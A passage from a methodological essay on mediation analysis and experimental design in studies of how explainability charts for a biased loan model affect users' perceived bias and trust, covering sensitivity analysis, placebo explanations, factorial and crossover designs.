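If every effect is linear and the same size for everyone, the problem goes away, and the researcher can multiply the coefficients along each path. That is a strong assumption about how people respond to charts. The researcher in this example could instead ask how much trust changes when perceived bias is set to a particular value, but that would measure the effect of perceived bias on trust rather than the part of the chart's effect that passes through perceived bias.

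### Noisy measures and yes-or-no outcomes

All the errors so far make the pathway look stronger than it is, but random error in the measure of perceived bias usually makes it look weaker. Suppose a chart raises perceived bias by 0.5, each point of perceived bias lowers trust by 0.5, and the chart affects trust in no other way. The true indirect effect is then −0.25, and the direct effect is zero. If half of the variation in the bias score within each arm is random error, the regression will give b = −0.25 and indirect and direct effects of −0.125 each, so perceived bias will appear to account for only half of the chart's effect on trust.

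There is no reason to expect noise and hidden suspicion to cancel out in any given study. Cole and Preacher (2014), in *Manifest Variable Path Analysis*, warn that as measurement error affects more of a dataset, path coefficients can be too large or too small, and that even a little error can make a correct model look invalid. The rule about underestimation also holds only if the error is random. A bored or annoyed user may mark the model down on every question, which raises perceived bias and lowers trust together, as suspicion does. Adding up answers over seven cases averages out careless slips, but not annoyance that lasts for the whole survey.

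Researchers often analyse yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user follows or overrides the model's advice, with nonlinear models like probit regression, then mistakenly multiply the coefficients as if the models were linear. Imai, Keele and colleagues reanalysed the immigration experiment, where the outcome was a choice among a few ordered answers. Multiplying the coefficients gave an indirect effect of 0.347, larger than the total effect of 0.195. When they instead predicted each person's answer with anxiety at its treated and untreated levels, and took the difference, the indirect effect was 0.105.

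### How strong would the hidden trait have to be?

No one can test sequential ignorability, so statisticians use *sensitivity analysis* to find out how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. The version in the 2011 article by Imai and colleagues uses ρ, the correlation between the error terms (what each equation leaves unexplained) of the perceived-bias and trust equations. If no hidden trait affects both variables, ρ is zero. The researcher recalculates the indirect effect for other values of ρ and reports which value makes the effect zero.

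In the immigration experiment, the effect through anxiety falls to zero at ρ = 0.43, and its 95% interval includes zero once ρ exceeds 0.34. Imai and colleagues also express ρ in terms of shares of variation. If a single hidden trait mattered equally for anxiety and for opposition to immigration, a ρ of 0.43 would mean that the trait explained 43% of the variation the equations leave unexplained in each. Readers can then judge whether a trait such as a fearful disposition could plausibly matter that much. In another experiment on news stories, the mediated effect fell to zero at ρ = 0.48, so the anxiety result is slightly more fragile.

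In the suspicion example, the true value of ρ is −0.5, so the true indirect effect is zero. The analysis would correctly show that the effect is zero at ρ = −0.5, but not that this is the true value of ρ.

A rough sensitivity analysis is possible for the loan study. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports coefficients and sums of squares that imply a correlation of about −0.8 between perceived bias and trust among people with equal comprehension. In a linear model, this is also the value of ρ at which the indirect effect vanishes. To produce it, a single hidden trait would have to explain around 80% of the leftover variation in both scores. General suspicion of algorithms is unlikely to explain that much on its own, which counts in favour of the pathway. But −0.8 is a remarkably strong correlation between two attitudes, and it could also arise if both sets of questions partly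 measured the same overall opinion of the model. The calculation also treats comprehension as if the researchers had randomised it.

Other methods require the analyst to judge the hidden trait's two links separately. *MediPFN* (2026) gives a bound for a trait that people either have or lack. The error in the indirect effect is at most G × D, where G is the largest difference the trait makes to the outcome, and D is the largest difference between the arms in how common the trait is among people with the same value of the mediator. If suspicious users trust the model 10 points less than others, and their share differs between charts by at most 0.2 at any level of perceived bias, the error is at most 2 points. An estimated indirect effect of −6 would still be negative after allowing for that error, but with an estimate of −1.5 the true effect could be zero.

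Ohnishi and Li allow the distortion to vary with the chart and with the level of perceived bias. They show that the distortion at each level is at most √(v(γ − 1)), where v is the variance in expected trust due to the hidden trait and γ is the largest factor by which any value of the trait can be over-represented among people at that level. If the standard deviation is 5 trust points (v = 25) and no trait value is over-represented by more than a factor of 2 (γ = 2), the limit is 5 points in each arm. They suggest basing v on the variation in trust that the measured variables leave unexplained, which at least keeps the researcher from picking a convenient number.

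All of these methods need a judgement from outside the data, and no threshold separates a safe result from an unsafe one. The ρ method also covers only hidden traits that exist before the treatment. It assumes that perceived bias comes before trust, and it doesn't address comprehension or anything else that the chart itself changes. In a study of explanations, these may well be more serious problems than hidden traits.

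### Is it still worth fitting one?

Imai and colleagues recognize these problems but still defend mediation analysis because they consider the study of mechanisms "too important to abandon". Part of their argument is that all observational research relies on untestable assumptions about hidden common causes, yet social scientists do not reject all of it. They ask researchers to state the assumption, report how sensitive the result is to it, and look for designs that depend on it less.

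On this view, a mediation estimate is conditional on its assumptions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people with explainability charts. Perceived understanding and perceived trust both rose, and each extra point of change in understanding went with 0.68 points of change in trust. Because the researchers measured understanding but did not manipulate it, they write that the indirect effect "does not by itself establish a causal mechanism".

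Critics doubt that such caveats do much good. Bullock, Green and Ha, in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, had already argued that the usual regressions give biased answers, and *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* argues that researchers have largely ignored decades of such warnings from statisticians. It recommends changing the experiment instead, so that different versions of the treatment affect different mediators. Incentives are also a worry, because journals like papers that explain why an effect occurs, the software takes a few clicks, and a stock sentence about future experiments takes no effort. A reader learns more from a caveat that names the specific assumption and what would violate it.

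Both sides of this disagreement want better experiments, and neither thinks that a significant indirect effect proves a mechanism. They differ on how useful the estimate is until those experiments are done. In the loan study, it had some use as a screen. If perceived bias and trust had been unrelated among people with equal comprehension, the proposed pathway would have looked doubtful, and Kaufman and colleagues might reasonably have used their follow-up experiments to test something else. But the screen was weak, because the hypothesis was likely to pass whether or not it was true. Suspicion of algorithms, a bad first impression, and overlap between the two questionnaires would each have produced a negative relationship too.

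## What is learned by changing one feature of an explanation at a time?

The next step is to vary the explanations users see instead of relying on existing differences between users. A researcher makes two versions of a display that differ in only one feature, shows each to a different group, and compares the groups' average comprehension, perceived bias and trust. The three follow-up experiments by Kaufman and colleagues use this method.

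### Two displays, one difference

The method works if the groups are alike and the displays differ only in the feature under test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. The researcher has to keep the displays alike, and the simplest way is to make one by editing the other. If the researcher adds a number beside each bar of a bar chart and leaves the rest of the screen unchanged, any difference between the groups must come from the numbers.

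Even adding "−0.25" beside the bar for sex changes more than one thing, because the number shows the user both which way sex pushed the prediction and how far. This makes the edit a *bundled treatment*, one that changes several things at once, so the experiment measures only their joint effect. A lender choosing between two finished charts needs only the joint effect, but a designer who wants to know which part to copy needs the separate effects.

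Even when two screens differ in exactly one respect, that difference can alter several beliefs. A user who sees the printed numbers may conclude that sex counts for a lot, but also that the lender has nothing to hide, or that a model with outputs to two decimal places must be precise. Any of these beliefs could change her trust.

### What people infer from the word "democracy"

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in political science. *Information equivalence* is the condition that a treatment changes only the belief it is meant to change. Let Z be 1 or 0 depending on which version a person reads, and let B(Z) be her beliefs about everything in the scenario other than the feature of interest. The condition is that, for every person,

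B(1) = B(0)

Random assignment does not guarantee information equivalence, which concerns what people come to believe after reading. It only makes the two groups alike before they read anything.

The article's running example is whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. In 2015, Dafoe and colleagues recruited 3,080 Americans through Mechanical Turk to read about an unnamed country six months away from its first nuclear bomb. The text randomly described the country as a democracy or not a democracy. The researchers then asked about ten other characteristics of the country, most of which could affect support for an attack. They asked what these had been like ten years earlier, so that people would be less likely to treat them as results of democracy.

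In the basic version of the text, all ten beliefs differed between the groups. People who read "democracy" imagined a richer country, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an ally and trading partner of the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, that may have been because they thought it was an ally.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that such inferences are predictable because people fill in missing details using their rough knowledge of which things go together in the real world. A researcher can therefore list in advance the beliefs most likely to change. For a loan chart with more numbers, the list might include beliefs about the model's accuracy, the lender's openness and the software's quality.

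The article also tests three ways to stop these inferences:

- Asking people to treat the scenario as abstract made no difference.
- Stating the other details outright (for example, whether the country is an ally) reduced the differences on those details and on closely related ones, but left the rest.
- A story in which chance decided the matter worked best. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives, so that the democracy survives too, or dies, after which the army takes over.

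Stating details can also backfire. If the text places the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" becomes stronger evidence about its main religion. Stories in which chance decides the outcome can fail too. In another experiment, employees won or lost a lottery for free childcare places, but the two groups still formed different impressions of the company. Perhaps the winners assumed there were plenty of places.

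A study of charts could borrow this idea by telling participants that the survey software picks the amount of detail at random. They would then have less reason to draw conclusions about the lender from the chart they saw.

An experiment needs information equivalence when it tests the effect of a belief, such as whether perceiving bias lowers trust. If it tests how people react to a piece of information, such as a chart with numbers on it, random assignment is enough, because whatever people infer from the chart is part of its effect. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found signs that the researchers were aware of this issue in only 14% of them.

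### Three pairs of surveys

Kaufman and colleagues ran five new surveys with 380 usable participants. (They report recruiting 75 people per survey, which would make 375, so one of the two figures must be slightly off.) The surveys used the same seven loan applicants and the same questions as before. The effects below are all Cohen's d:

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
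| Printed values added to a Ceteris-Paribus plot | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| Fairer model, same type of display | −0.16 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| Display designed to make the same bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.20 |

Perceived bias and trust moved in opposite directions each time, as the researchers had predicted. They take this as support for a direct causal link between the two, although a treatment can change two outcomes without either affecting the other. They report that every difference is statistically significant, mostly at p < 0.001. Such low p-values are surprising for effects of about 0.2 with 75 people per arm, and suggest that the tests counted each person more than once.

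### Numbers on a line graph

In the first experiment, one group saw the plain Ceteris-Paribus plots and had to judge how much each input mattered from the shape of its graph. The other group could hover over a plot to see the numbers. In the example Kaufman and colleagues give, the model's prediction is 0.413 and the applicant's age of 55 contributes +0.07.

The mouse-over adds the model's output and the direction and size of each input's influence at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A user might perceive more bias because she now sees how much the applicant's sex affects the output, or because she now sees that the output is a refusal.

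These three items are nearly the same as the answers to the comprehension test, so the large gain in comprehension mainly shows that people found and read the numbers. It is weaker evidence that they understood the model in any deeper sense.

The mouse-over also makes the display interactive. In the exploratory *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people reported substantially higher trust with an interactive counterfactual explanation than with static ones, but the interactive version also differed in content, so the comparison is only suggestive. If interactivity does raise trust, it partly offset the predicted drop here, and the numbers themselves lowered trust by more than 0.26. Some participants may also never have moved the mouse over a plot, so the experiment measures the effect of making the numbers available. The effect on people who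 read them is probably larger.

The size of the drop in trust is plausible given the earlier correlation of −0.28 between comprehension and trust. If that correlation were entirely due to comprehension lowering trust, a comprehension gain of 0.68 standard deviations would lower trust by about 0.68 × 0.28 = 0.19. The observed drop was 0.26.

### A fairer model

For the second experiment, Kaufman and colleagues built a composite display from features that had been associated with high comprehension or high perceived bias. It combined LIME's probability bar and table with a bar like the one in the SHAP force plot, in purple and green, and showed further details on mouse-over. One group saw it with the original biased model and the other with a fairer one.

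The constraint on the fairer model, called *demographic parity*, keeps the difference between two groups' approval rates below a small number ε:

P(loan | group 1) − P(loan | group 2) < ε

The original model was biased by age as well as sex. It approved 27% of people over 37 and 5.4% of people under 37.

It is hard to make a model fairer without changing anything else, and in this case the algorithm changed too. The original model was a LightGBM classifier, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fairer model was a random forest, which combines trees trained separately. Participants probably did not care about the algorithm itself, but a different algorithm can weight education, occupation and hours differently, and so change every bar in the display.

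The decisions probably matter more. To even out the approval rates, the fairer model must treat some applicants differently. This gave women and younger people more reason to expect a loan, and in the earlier surveys, people who expected a loan reported much higher trust. Their trust could therefore have risen out of self-interest. The surveys included questions about this expectation, but the paper does not report whether the answers differed between the two models.

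Accuracy also changed, from 0.814 to 0.790. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found in large randomised experiments that people's trust depends on both the accuracy researchers state and the accuracy people observe. The change is a minor worry for the loan study because it amounts to one extra error in about 42 cases, and participants saw seven cases, which did not show whether the recommendation was right. The fairer model was also the less accurate one, so a real difference in accuracy should have lowered trust in it. Perceived accuracy could still have affected trust, because a participant who thinks that a refused woman deserved her loan may conclude that the biased model makes mistakes and trust it less.

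(The small drop in comprehension is hard to interpret. The correct answers depend on the model, so the two groups were effectively taking different tests.)

Other researchers have kept the AI's performance fixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants in all five conditions saw eight science and mathematics problems, of which the AI answered four correctly. In the experiment with short biographies, Schoeffer and colleagues used only cases on which their two models agreed. The loan study could have used only applicants who got the same recommendation from the biased and the fairer model, so that only the explanations differed. But if the fairer model treated the matched man and woman alike, the researchers would have had to drop that pair, which was the most striking evidence of bias.

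### The same bias, less noticeable

The third experiment used the biased model in both groups, so the algorithm, decisions and accuracy were the same and only the composite display differed. Kaufman and colleagues tried to lower perceived bias by adding Ceteris-Paribus plots that appeared when users hovered over an input. They tried to raise it in another version by removing the x and y axes to simplify the display.

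Each display therefore differs from the original composite in its own way. The result could be due entirely to the added plots or entirely to the removal of the axes. It supports a conclusion about the two displays as wholes, but not about whether a designer should remove the axes.

The researchers describe the first display as one "designed to obscure model bias", which is slightly odd because they added a Ceteris-Paribus plot for sex. This plot shows what the model would predict for the same applicant if she were a man, which is very direct evidence of sex discrimination. The display that lowered perceived bias therefore contained more evidence of bias. Perhaps users never opened that plot or overlooked it among the others. The extra plots may also have made the system look thorough, as additional charts seem to have done in the study of bar-exam predictions. If users could not find the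 evidence, it needs a better position on the screen, but if the display impressed them, moving the plot might not help.

In the second experiment, the group with the biased model saw the original composite, which has axes and no added plots. Comparing that group with each group in the third experiment would give a first indication of which change mattered, without requiring new participants. The paper does not report this comparison.

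### Who took which survey?

These conclusions assume that the groups were alike to begin with. Kaufman and colleagues call these three studies controlled experiments, but they do not report random assignment for them or for the original six surveys, and they give no dates for any of them. In contrast, Röber and colleagues report randomly assigning each participant to one of four explanation conditions, and then separately to one of several display options.

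The lack of formal random allocation may have done little harm if two surveys went live together under the same title and people ended up in one or the other more or less by accident. But timing is a clear problem in the first experiment. For the plain Ceteris-Paribus plots, Kaufman and colleagues reused the results from the original six-display comparison instead of recruiting a new group. They designed the experiment in response to that comparison's findings, so the group that saw the printed numbers must have come later.

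Experimental arms that researchers run at different times are *non-concurrent*, and any change between the two dates becomes part of the apparent effect. For example, people who take surveys on a weekday morning may differ from those who take them at the weekend, or a news story about a sexist algorithm could break between the two runs. Researchers can compare the groups' ages and education, but not every trait that affects how people react to a loan model.

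Reusing an arm after seeing its results creates another problem. Of the six original displays, the plain Ceteris-Paribus plots had the lowest perceived bias (10.5, against an average of 13.0) and the highest trust (58.3, against 51.9). An extreme score is usually partly luck, here perhaps a group that happened to include few sceptics. If the researchers had repeated exactly the same survey, with no printed numbers, they should have expected scores somewhat closer to the average, with more perceived bias and less trust, as they found in the actual experiment.

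A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that this drift towards the average would shift each score by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with reported effects of 0.22 and −0.26. The drift could therefore account for a good part of these effects, but probably not all of them, and it is far too small to explain the gain in comprehension. An inexpensive remedy would be to recruit another 75 people for the plain plots at the same time as the group with numbers, and have the software assign people at random.

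Another option is to show every participant all the versions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with AI recommendations plus explanations about fairness. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the three conditions so that practice and tiredness would affect them equally. Because each person is compared with herself, the results can't be explained by differences between groups of people. The design is less suited to studying perceived bias because, whatever the order, someone who notices in the first display that the model penalises women will probably remember it when she sees the second.

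### Changing several features separately

A *factorial design* varies two or more features independently and includes every combination. For the third experiment, this would mean four displays. With invented scores for perceived bias, the results might look like this:

| | Axes kept | Axes removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added plots | 14 | 15 |
| Added plots | 12 | 13 |

Kaufman and colleagues compared the display with added plots and axes to the one with neither, a difference of 15 − 12 = 3 points in this example. Using the other two cells, we can separate the effects of the two features. Adding the plots lowers perceived bias by two points and including axes lowers it by one, regardless of whether the other feature is present. The researchers have already tested three of these four displays, counting the one from the second experiment, so only the version with added plots and no axes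 is missing.

Factorial designs also use participants efficiently. With 300 people and three arms (the original display, one with added plots and one without axes), each change is tested by comparing 100 people with another 100. With four arms of 75, one for each combination of the two changes, each change is tested by comparing 150 people with another 150, because every participant is included in both comparisons. However, each added feature doubles the number of arms. Separating the output, direction and size of influence in the first experiment would take eight displays, including some awkward ones, such as a contribution of "0.07" with no sign.

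The features might also interact. Removing the axes might make bias more noticeable in a simple display but have no effect in a cluttered one. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so researchers should decide beforehand which interactions matter.

The interaction between the display and the model would matter here. Suppose the researchers had shown both displays from the third experiment with the biased model and with the fairer one. If the added plots hide bias, they should lower perceived bias a lot for the biased model and hardly at all for the fairer one. If they lower it equally for both, they are making people less critical in general.

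### Explanations with nothing in them

Many studies compare an explanation with no explanation, which also changes several features at once. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale when explainability charts came with an explanation written by a language model. People in that condition learned more about the chart, but they also had more to read and could see that someone had made an effort to explain it.

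A *placebo explanation* has the same length, format and tone as the real one but contains no relevant information. The idea comes from social psychology research in which people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested it with a prototype that recommends food. The 30 participants got no explanation, a placebo or a real explanation, and trust was similar in the placebo and real explanation groups. This is weak evidence at most, because each group had only about ten people.

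*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used mismatched explanations as a placebo. Participants judged how large a model's error was, and some got a well-written explanation that belonged to a different case. Average confidence was 3.81 with no written explanation, 3.90 with the mismatched one and 3.95 with the real one. Of the real explanation's total effect of 0.14, 0.09 comes from having any explanation and 0.05 from having the right one. The 0.05 difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Without the placebo arm, it would have been natural to credit the content with the full 0.14. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved the accuracy of people's judgements.

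A placebo would also help with the third loan experiment. The Ceteris-Paribus plots could be compared with equally complicated graphs showing, say, how many people of each age were in the census data. If these graphs raised trust as much as the real plots did, the information in the real plots would not be the reason trust rose.

A placebo explanation can have an effect of its own. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a plausible but bogus explanation than when it gave none. According to the literature review in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a study of content moderation found that placebo explanations lowered perceived bias when the moderator was a human but not when it was an AI. It is therefore best to have both a placebo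 arm and an arm with no explanation, because with only the placebo, a researcher might mistake harm done by the bogus explanation for a benefit of the real one.

### Beliefs that should stay where they are

A *manipulation check* tests whether participants noticed the treatment. The comprehension score in the first loan experiment is a fairly good one. It would be more direct to record whether people moved the mouse over the plot for sex, or to ask them afterwards how much sex had counted. If a change to the display has no effect on trust, such a check helps distinguish people who saw the numbers and did not care from people who never saw them.

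A treatment that passes the check changed what it was supposed to change, but it may also have changed something else. To find out, Dafoe and colleagues recommend *placebo tests*, which are unrelated to placebo explanations. The researcher asks about beliefs that the treatment should not change, such as those about the ten characteristics of the country, and compares the answers between arms. The best beliefs to ask about are those that people might plausibly revise and that would affect the outcome if they did.

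A study that changes an explanation should first check whether the change also affects how accurate people think the model is. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. A display that makes bias easier to see could also make a model look less accurate, which would lower trust even among people who do not mind the bias.

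The loan surveys contain one question that could serve as a rough placebo test. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Computer models can be trusted to make human decisions." Removing the axes from one chart should not much change this opinion about computers in general. Kaufman and colleagues added this answer to the trust score. If they analysed it separately and it had changed as much as trust in the loan model, either the displays had changed people's general mood or the groups had differed from the start.

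With 75 people per arm, a placebo test has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations on a difference, so it could miss a shift in another belief as large as the shift in perceived bias. If the test does detect a shift, the experiment can still be informative, depending on whether that shift would raise or lower trust. For example, if printed numbers make a model look more precise, this should raise trust, so a fall in trust is more convincing.

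### Which total effects hold up?

The third experiment gives the clearest evidence about displays, because the biased model and its decisions were the same in both groups. If the groups were comparable, a busier display with extra plots led people to perceive less bias and trust the model more than a simpler display did. Both effects are small, and because the displays differed in several ways, neither effect can be attributed to a single change.

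The second experiment found the largest effect on trust, and the difference in accuracy does not explain it. Replacing the biased model with the fairer one probably lowered perceived bias and raised trust. But the replacement also changed loan decisions, so 0.44 estimates the effect of the whole replacement rather than of fairness alone.

The printed numbers almost certainly raised scores on the comprehension test. Their effects on perceived bias and trust are less certain than the other results, because the comparison group came from an earlier survey and had unusually favourable scores there. The best guess is still that the numbers lowered trust, but probably by less than 0.26.

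## What experiment could show that the effect runs through perceived bias?

In all three of the loan study's follow-up experiments, trust and perceived bias moved in opposite directions. Even if a researcher repeated them with random assignment and far more participants and found the same pattern, that would not by itself show that the display lowered trust by making people perceive more bias. Drawing that conclusion would rely on an *intermediate outcome test*, in which a researcher shows that a treatment changes a supposed mediator and takes this as evidence of the mechanism.

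Intermediate outcome tests are common. Blackwell and colleagues reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals and found 161 that tested a mechanism. About 40% of these used intermediate outcome tests, and only 10% used formal mediation analysis. Researchers who distrust mediation analysis like the test because it seems to require only random assignment. Blackwell and colleagues show that it depends on substantial further assumptions, and they call leaving these unstated "assumption smuggling".

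### People who react the other way

In the earlier example, 60 users in 100 perceived bias after seeing the bar chart, and 30 in 100 after seeing the line graphs. Some users would perceive bias with either display and some with neither. *Compliers* would perceive it only with the bar chart, and *defiers* only with the line graphs. The experiment shows that compliers outnumber defiers by 30 in 100, but there could be 30 compliers and no defiers, or 50 compliers and 20 defiers.

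Only compliers and defiers can have an indirect effect, since nobody else's perceived bias depends on the display. The average indirect effect is therefore:

(share of compliers × effect of perceiving bias on their trust) − (share of defiers × effect of perceiving bias on their trust)

Suppose that, among 100 participants, the display causes 20 to perceive bias (compliers) and stops another 20 from perceiving it (defiers). The display then has no average effect on perceived bias, and the test would seem to rule the pathway out. But if perceiving bias eliminates the compliers' trust and does not affect the defiers' trust, the indirect effect on trust is −20 percentage points. A positive result can also mislead, because perceiving bias may not lower the compliers' trust.

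An intermediate outcome test can rule a pathway out if there are no defiers, meaning that the treatment moves everyone's mediator in the same direction or not at all. This assumption is called *monotonicity*. In the example, it implies that the bar chart changed the perceived bias of exactly 30 users in 100, so the indirect effect cannot be below −30 points. It cannot be above +15 either, because only 15 of the users who perceive bias with the bar chart trust the model. Random assignment alone gave a range of −55 to +45. If the two displays had produced equal perceived bias, the indirect effect would have to be zero, and the researcher could have dropped the pathway.

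The range still includes zero, though, and Blackwell and colleagues prove that it always will, even if the researcher also knows that perceiving bias lowers trust on average. This is because the indirect effect depends on the compliers, who may differ from the average participant.

Two reanalyses show how little an experiment may establish about an effect through a mediator. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman, some participants read and summarised a story about an undocumented immigrant or a transgender person. This raised the share with low prejudice by 3 percentage points and the share concerned about the group's suffering by 4 points. Under random assignment alone, the effect through concern could be anywhere from −39 to +50 points. Assuming monotonicity narrows this to about −5 to +4, so concern might explain the whole effect or none of it. In the other experiment, students in Santiago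 toured a museum about the victims of Pinochet's dictatorship. The tour raised negative emotions by 46 points and support for democratic institutions by 15, but under random assignment alone the effect through emotions could be anywhere from −22 to +80 points. Monotonicity is plausible here, since such a museum is unlikely to reduce anyone's negative emotions, but the narrower range still includes zero.

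Monotonicity could fail for a loan chart. A user who had never thought about sexism in lending may see the bar for sex and perceive more bias. Another, who had assumed that any lending algorithm is thoroughly sexist, may find the bar shorter than she feared and perceive less. Blackwell and colleagues suggest using a machine-learning method called a causal forest to estimate the treatment's effect on the mediator separately for many kinds of people, and looking for groups in which the effect has the wrong sign. They found such groups in the prejudice experiment and none in the museum experiment. The check can wrongly flag a group, because noisy estimates can fall below zero by chance, and it can miss defiers in a group where compliers outnumber them.

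Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, test a different claim, that the treatment affects the outcome *only* through the mediator. In the 100-user example, if there are no defiers, the 30 users who perceive bias with the line graphs would also perceive it with the bar chart. Ten of them trust the model. If the chart affects trust only through perceived bias, those ten would trust it with the bar chart too, so at least ten users in the bar-chart group should both perceive bias and trust the model. There are 15, which is consistent with the claim. If there were only five, at least five of the 30 would have lost trust even though they perceive bias either way, so the chart would have to affect trust by some other route. Blackwell and colleagues find the claim less interesting where an effect has many mechanisms. It is worth testing for the loan model because perceived bias accounted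 for almost all of the effect in the original study's regression.

### One experiment for each arrow

The *causal-chain approach* uses a separate experiment to test the weak point, the link from perceived bias to trust. Imai and colleagues warn that this approach generally fails when people differ. One experiment assigns displays at random and measures perceived bias. The other changes perceived bias at random, say with a news report about the model, and measures trust. If both effects exist, the researcher multiplies them to estimate the effect that runs through perceived bias.

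Suppose the users fall into two equal halves. Let *a* be the change in perceived bias that the chart causes, and *b* the change in trust that each extra point of perceived bias causes:

| | a | b | Change in trust through perceived bias (a × b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of users | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Other half | −1 | −3 | +3 |
| Average | +1 | −1 | +3 |

The display experiment would correctly find an average effect of +1, and the news experiment one of −1. Their product is −1, so the researcher would report that the chart lowers trust through perceived bias, when it actually raises everyone's trust by three points through that path.

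People like those in the table could plausibly exist. Those with *b* = +1 could be men whom the bias favours. They see from the chart that the model marks women down, and they trust it more because they expect it to approve them. Some participants in the investment experiment chose between models in this way. The people with *a* = −1 and *b* = −3 could be women who expected more bias. The chart slightly lowers the bias they perceive, and perceived bias greatly reduces their trust.

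The size of the error follows from a standard identity:

average of (a × b) = (average a × average b) + covariance of a and b

Here the covariance is 4, and −1 + 4 = 3. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size, so the chain gives the right sign whenever that product is smaller than the size of the product of the two averages. In the example, both standard deviations are 2 and both averages have a size of 1, so the right sign is not guaranteed. This is a problem for research on displays, where average effects tend to be small. When the average effect is 0.2 standard deviations, individual effects can easily vary by more than that.

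The sign is also correct if the chart never lowers anyone's perceived bias and perceived bias never raises anyone's trust. A less demanding precaution is to run both experiments on the same kinds of people, multiply the two effects separately for each group, such as men and women, and then average the products. This recovers the +3 if people within each group respond alike.

### Setting perceived bias as well as the display

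Imai and colleagues propose designs that combine the two experiments more usefully. In the *parallel design*, the researcher randomly splits the sample into two groups. People in the first group see a randomly chosen display and form their own view of the model's bias. People in the second group also see a randomly chosen display, but the researcher sets how much bias each person perceives.

The part of the experiment where people form their own beliefs about bias gives the total effect of the display on trust. The part where the experimenter sets those beliefs gives the direct effect, which is the difference in trust between displays at a given level of perceived bias, averaged over the levels people reach on their own. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

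This subtraction is valid under two assumptions. *Consistency* means that a person reports the same trust at a given level of perceived bias whether she arrived at it herself or the researcher set it. Imai and colleagues note that without consistency, the part of the experiment in which the researcher sets perceived bias provides no information about the mechanism. *No interaction* means that perceived bias affects a person's trust equally under both displays. This must hold for each person, because averages can hide violations. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the mediator's average effect is the same under both treatments and the true indirect effect is 1, the largest possible, but the subtraction gives 0.

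The design is easiest to picture when researchers can control the mediator physically. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in a brain area that may govern the rejection of unfair offers. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was active, which makes the consistency assumption believable. The no-interaction assumption looks doubtful, because the pulses affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones.

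Even without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design can sometimes reveal whether an indirect effect is positive or negative.

### Filling in the missing number

The *crossover design* is meant to measure the quantity that an ordinary experiment cannot observe. Each person sees both displays in random order. After the first, the researcher records the person's perceived bias and trust. The researcher then shows the other display while holding perceived bias at the recorded level.

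Ana, the invented user from earlier, would report trust of 60 with the line graphs and 40 with the bar chart. If she sees the line graphs first and then the bar chart, with her perceived bias held at its line-graph level, she reports 52, the number that nobody could observe before. The 40 comes from people like her who see the bar chart first, so the indirect effect is 40 − 52 = −12. The design requires consistency and no *carry-over*, meaning that the first display must not affect how people respond to the second. Both assumptions need to hold only on average, and the researcher no longer has to assume no-interaction.

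Imai and colleagues suggest a hiring study of this kind. Researchers would collect real résumés from African American applicants and send out each one under both the applicant's own name and a typically white name. The qualifications stay unchanged, so any difference in callbacks is the part of race's effect that does not pass through qualifications. The two versions go to different employers so that seeing one cannot affect the response to the other.

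The loan study can't use this method. A researcher can hold fixed the qualifications printed on a résumé, but not perceived bias, because it is a belief and a user who has noticed the bar for sex will remember it.

### Nudging a belief

Even if researchers cannot set people's beliefs, they can influence them. In the *parallel encouragement design*, researchers randomly assign people to get a message that should raise the mediator, a message that should lower it, or no message. They randomise the treatment at the same time.

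Consistency now means that the nudge affects the outcome only through the mediator. The design also needs monotonicity, which means that the nudge doesn't move anyone's mediator in the opposite of the intended direction. Imai and colleagues discuss the example of anxiety, the mediator in the immigration experiment. Psychologists often make people anxious by asking them to write about a time they felt anxious. This task would violate monotonicity if it calmed some participants, and it would violate consistency if participants took it as a hint that the study was about the dangers of immigration.

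For yes-or-no variables, the design gives a range for the indirect effect, both for everybody and for the people whom the nudges can move. Imai and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated population that matched the immigration data. With the negative story held fixed, the true effect through anxiety was 0.301 for everybody and 0.392 for the people whom the nudges could move. The ranges were:

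| What the researcher randomises | Range for the indirect effect |
| --- | --- |
| The story only | −0.175 to 0.825 |
| The story, and anxiety in half the sample (parallel design) | 0.090 to 0.693 |
| The story and a nudge, effect for everybody | 0.026 to 0.718 |
| The story and a nudge, effect for people the nudges can move | 0.089 to 0.686 |

Randomising a nudge was enough to show that the effect was positive. With the other stories held fixed, the true effects were close to zero, and every range included zero. These ranges come from a simulation in which all the assumptions hold and there is no sampling error, so a real study would do worse.

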